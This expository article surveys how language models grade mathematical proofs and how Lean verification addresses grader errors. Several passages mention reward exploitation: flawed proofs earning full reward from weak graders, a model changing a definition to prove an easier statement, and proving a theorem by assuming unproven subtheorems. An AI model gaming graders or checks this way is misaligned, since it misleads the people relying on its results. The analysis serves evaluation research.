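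MABGrader is based on the idea that judging a proposed grade may be easier than producing one. For each grade from 0 to 7, a model writes a justification. The same model, with a different prompt, then rates how fair a grade is from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. Because ratings vary, plausible grades are worth rating more than once, and implausible ones as little as possible.

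This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each grade is a machine. After trying every grade once, the program always picks the grade g with the highest value of

μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ_g is the average reward of grade g so far, N_g is how often the program has tried it, and t is the number of the current round. The second term favours grades with few ratings. Ospanov and colleagues set c to 0.25 and ran 16 rounds.

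Suppose that after eight rounds, grade 3 has a reward of 0.75, grade 2 has 0.5 and the others have less. The program tries grade 3 again and gets a reward of 0.5. Grade 3's average falls to 0.625 and its value to 0.625 + 0.25√(2 ln 10 / 2) = 1.00. Grade 2, with only one rating, has the value 0.5 + 0.25√(2 ln 10) = 1.04, so the program tries it next.

The table compares this method with the most common score from 16 ordinary runs using ProofGrader's prompt. A positive bias again means leniency.

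| Model | QWK, ordinary runs | QWK, MABGrader | Bias, ordinary runs | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader improves on ProofGrader by 26.4% in QWK. That figure matches the average of the four relative improvements in the table, one of which is zero. The method mainly helps models that are too lenient. Having to defend a score of 2 as well as a score of 6 may make them give more weight to the flaws in a proof. MABGrader didn't improve the QWK of the most accurate model, and all four models remain below the human annotators.

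The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade answers to open questions. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it was measured on only 48 solutions, all to the same six problems.

### Lenient graders and strict graders

In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade university-level proofs by five models, with Gemini 3.0 Pro in both groups. The 272 problems came from ten fields, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. Human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. A grading model's leniency rate is the share it passed of the proofs that the experts failed, and its harshness rate is the share it failed of the proofs that the experts passed.

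| Grader | Proofs passed | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

I calculated the last two harshness rates from the other figures. DeepSeek-V3 has the pass rate closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as the best alignment, but this is partly because its two kinds of error cancel out. A pass rate is a poor way to choose a grader, since DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the experts on about 21% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro on about 18%.

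The bias depended strongly on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on a 0-to-1 scale, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalized proofs for not deriving standard steps that the experts took for granted. A single correction for leniency would therefore make some scores less accurate.

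Gonzalez and colleagues also gave each grader two rubrics for every problem. The expert rubric lets a proof skip steps that are trivial to a specialist, while the course rubric penalises a proof for citing advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's mean absolute error was 0.13 with the expert rubric and 0.14 with the course rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions. This is plausible, but the human experts used only the expert rubric. A grader that followed the course rubric should have agreed with them less, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro's grades under that rubric were right.

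*AdvancedMathBench* has newer results. Models judged 888 proofs that experts had labelled valid or invalid. The last column also requires the right reasons.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
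| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score with reasons, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost two thirds of the invalid proofs, although it ranked second at writing proofs for the benchmark's undergraduate problems. GPT-5.5 more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting valid proofs. In a sample of its errors, it was too strict in 94 of 95 such rejections, for example about a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation.

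On 31 of the harder problems, the models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Skill at proving theorems seems to make a grader better at finding flaws but not at deciding which flaws matter, which human experts also disagree about.

By October 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues were testing successors such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, which are much stronger at mathematics. These models are probably better graders too, since the correlation above suggests that they will miss fewer errors, but it gives no reason to expect fairer partial credit.

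### Stricter than the teaching assistants

The graders in a university course were too strict. Mahinpei and colleagues used o3-mini to grade the proof question that six teaching assistants also graded. Two copies of the model each chose a description of the student's answer from the marking list, and a third copy picked the better choice. The third copy's pick matched the graduate assistants' choice on 67.3% of answers and the undergraduate assistants' on 62.7%, while the two groups of assistants matched each other on 86.7%.

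The model usually found real mistakes but rated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took off marks for skipped steps that were considered routine in the course, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor. On the last of the five parts, which depended on earlier ones, its grades agreed with each group's on only a third of the answers, while the assistants agreed with each other on 93.3%.

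The same strictness was useful in written feedback. Another 13 assistants ranked comments without knowing who had written them. When a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the model had all commented, the model's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more than any other option. The assistants liked its thorough explanations of major errors but found it wordy when the answer was right. Having the model draft comments while people assign the marks seems sensible for a course with assistants.

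The study covered one small model and 30 students in one course, so it doesn't show that language models are strict with students in general. Strictness also depends on the prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested one Qwen3 model as a judge of competition proofs with different prompts. With a general prompt for finding mistakes, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt designed for olympiad problems changed these figures to 87% and 58%.

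### Graders that look at the wrong features

A grader can agree with experts without understanding the proofs. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus with a rule that doesn't involve reading the mathematics. A proof counts as correct if it contains a line of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle", and otherwise counts as incorrect. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

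A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts reached 75.3% accuracy. It worked because models were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. An accuracy of 75% on such data is therefore weak evidence that a language-model grader can follow a proof.

Formatting affects real graders as well. In QEDBench, the scores from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting commands in a proof (correlations of 0.16 and 0.17), while GPT-5.2 Pro's did not. The effect is small, but training could enlarge it.

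### Scores as training rewards

When a model learns from graded proofs, the grader's mistakes can affect what it learns. *QED-Nano*, for example, trains a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. During training, the model writes 16 proofs of a problem, and a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores each proof using the scheme.

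A proof becomes more likely only if it scores above the average for its problem. Suppose four proofs get 0, 0, 1 and 3 points. The average is 1, so training shifts the model towards the proof with 3 points. If the reward were 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, all four would get 0, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. This is why partial credit is most valuable on hard problems. The researchers still had to remove problems on which every attempt failed and problems the original model could already solve easily.

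QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench and 45% on ProofBench. It scored 57% and 63% when allowed repeated rounds of summary and revision, using up to 2 million tokens (word fragments) per problem. Scores on both tests rose during the training with graded rewards. Part of the final model's performance came from earlier training, in which it learned to imitate proofs by a much larger model, DeepSeek-Math-V2.

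The researchers chose GPT-OSS-20B as the grader partly for speed, since slow grading delays training. In their preliminary tests, it did nearly as well as the larger GPT-OSS-120B. But *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that small models, including these two, accept flawed proofs more often than the leading models do. The marking schemes should reduce this risk. If the grader still consistently misses some flaws, a proof with such a flaw earns the same reward as a correct one and is often easier to write.

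Researchers can train a grader by rewarding it for agreeing with human labels. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 model. With one of their prompts, training raised the share of accepted competition proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%, and the model still accepted 95% of the correct proofs.

They then tested the model on solutions with a numerical answer, half of which were right. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the noise. It accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers before training, but only 17% after. Some of the right-answer solutions it rejected may have had bad reasoning, but the researchers suspect that the model had learned to recognise badly justified proofs by their style and had become stricter, while hardly improving at judging the mathematics.

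### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean avoids these problems by checking every step of a formal proof. Its verdict doesn't depend on a prompt, the style of the proof or how many times the checker is run. Lean requires a proof of claims such as "it suffices to check n < 40", which a tired referee may accept without one.

This reliability matters most when a model can try many times. Suppose a language-model grader accepts 5% of invalid proofs and its errors are independent. If a model submits 64 invalid proofs of a statement, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%. With Lean, making more attempts does not increase the risk that an invalid proof is accepted.

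Proof checkers can also verify counterexamples. To refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, a model can give n = 40 with a formal proof that 1681 is not prime. Lean then checks that 40 is an allowed value and that the proof shows the property fails, so graders don't have to decide how many points to deduct for missing verification.

ArXivLean, by Dekoninck and colleagues, applies proof checking to recent research. The model receives a theorem in ordinary language and in Lean and must write a Lean proof, which can include any number of auxiliary lemmas. It can run the checker while it works. A tool called Comparator checks that the final proof proves the original statement, since a model might otherwise change a definition and prove something easier.

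| Model | ArXivLean, September 2026 | Final-answer questions, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.6% | 87.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.8% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 64.2% |

The best score corresponds to proofs of 25 of the 53 statements in the test. Among the top three models, the ranking in Lean is the reverse of the ranking on final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 benefits from its skill at programming. A low score in Lean can therefore mean either that a model didn't find a proof or that it found one but couldn't write it in Lean.

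They also point out that the test could include open problems, with each statement and its negation written in Lean. The model would have to prove one of the two. It could not earn credit for guessing the verdict, because every accepted proof would also establish whether the statement is true.

### Partial credit in Lean

Lean accepts a proof or rejects it. The n³ − n attempt would fail, because five checked values don't prove anything about other values of n. But if the model had stated divisibility by 2 as a separate lemma, Lean would accept the proof of that lemma, and a grader could give partial credit for it.

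Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, turn this into a score. They took existing Lean proofs of nearly a hundred classical theorems and extracted the supporting results, which they call subtheorems. Each becomes a separate task. If the original proof of a subtheorem uses earlier results, the task supplies them as assumptions. For a theorem T with m subtheorems, of which the model proves p, the coverage is

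Cov(T) = 100 × p/m.

In the n³ − n example, the subtheorems could be divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3. A model that proves only the first has 50% coverage. It could also prove the main theorem by assuming both subtheorems, including the one it can't prove. Pham and colleagues therefore count a theorem as fully proved only if the model proves the main statement and all the subtheorems.

Four small models each had up to 64 attempts per task. The best, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved about 46% of the tasks. It proved about 5% of the main theorems from the statement alone and 26% when the task also supplied the earlier results. The weakest, Goedel-Prover-SFT, proved 3.5% in both cases, so the earlier results didn't help it.

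Every subtheorem counts equally towards coverage, whether it is a line of algebra or the main idea. Pham and colleagues found that the models mostly proved the easy ones, so a coverage of 50% may represent much less than half of the difficulty. A marking scheme that reserves at least four of its seven points for the main steps avoids this weakness. Weighting the subtheorems by difficulty would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

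Coverage also differs from an examiner's partial credit. An examiner looks for useful parts in the proof that a contestant chose to write. TheoremBench divides a known proof into tasks and tests the model on each one, so the division reveals much of the plan. A model that takes a different approach to the theorem gets no coverage for its own lemmas.

### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, n − 1 is always less than n in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and the statement is false for n = 0. A model could correctly refute the formal statement without refuting the intended one.

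Comparator doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original claim, because it only compares the submission with the formal statement it was given. For ArXivLean, a researcher on the project who is experienced in Lean therefore checks every formal statement against the claim in the source paper. This is much quicker than reading a research proof, and each statement needs only one check for all models. But a mistake missed in that check affects every model's score on that question.

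The reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean. Without this selection, the models would score close to zero. The test therefore favours results with short statements in areas that Lean's libraries cover well, and 47.2% is not an estimate of how much current research Opus 5.5 could prove.

Language models still write most proofs in ordinary language, so Lean can check them only after a person or a model has translated them. A model may fill a gap or correct an error as it translates. In that case, an accepted translation shows that the theorem is true, but the original proof may deserve only partial credit.
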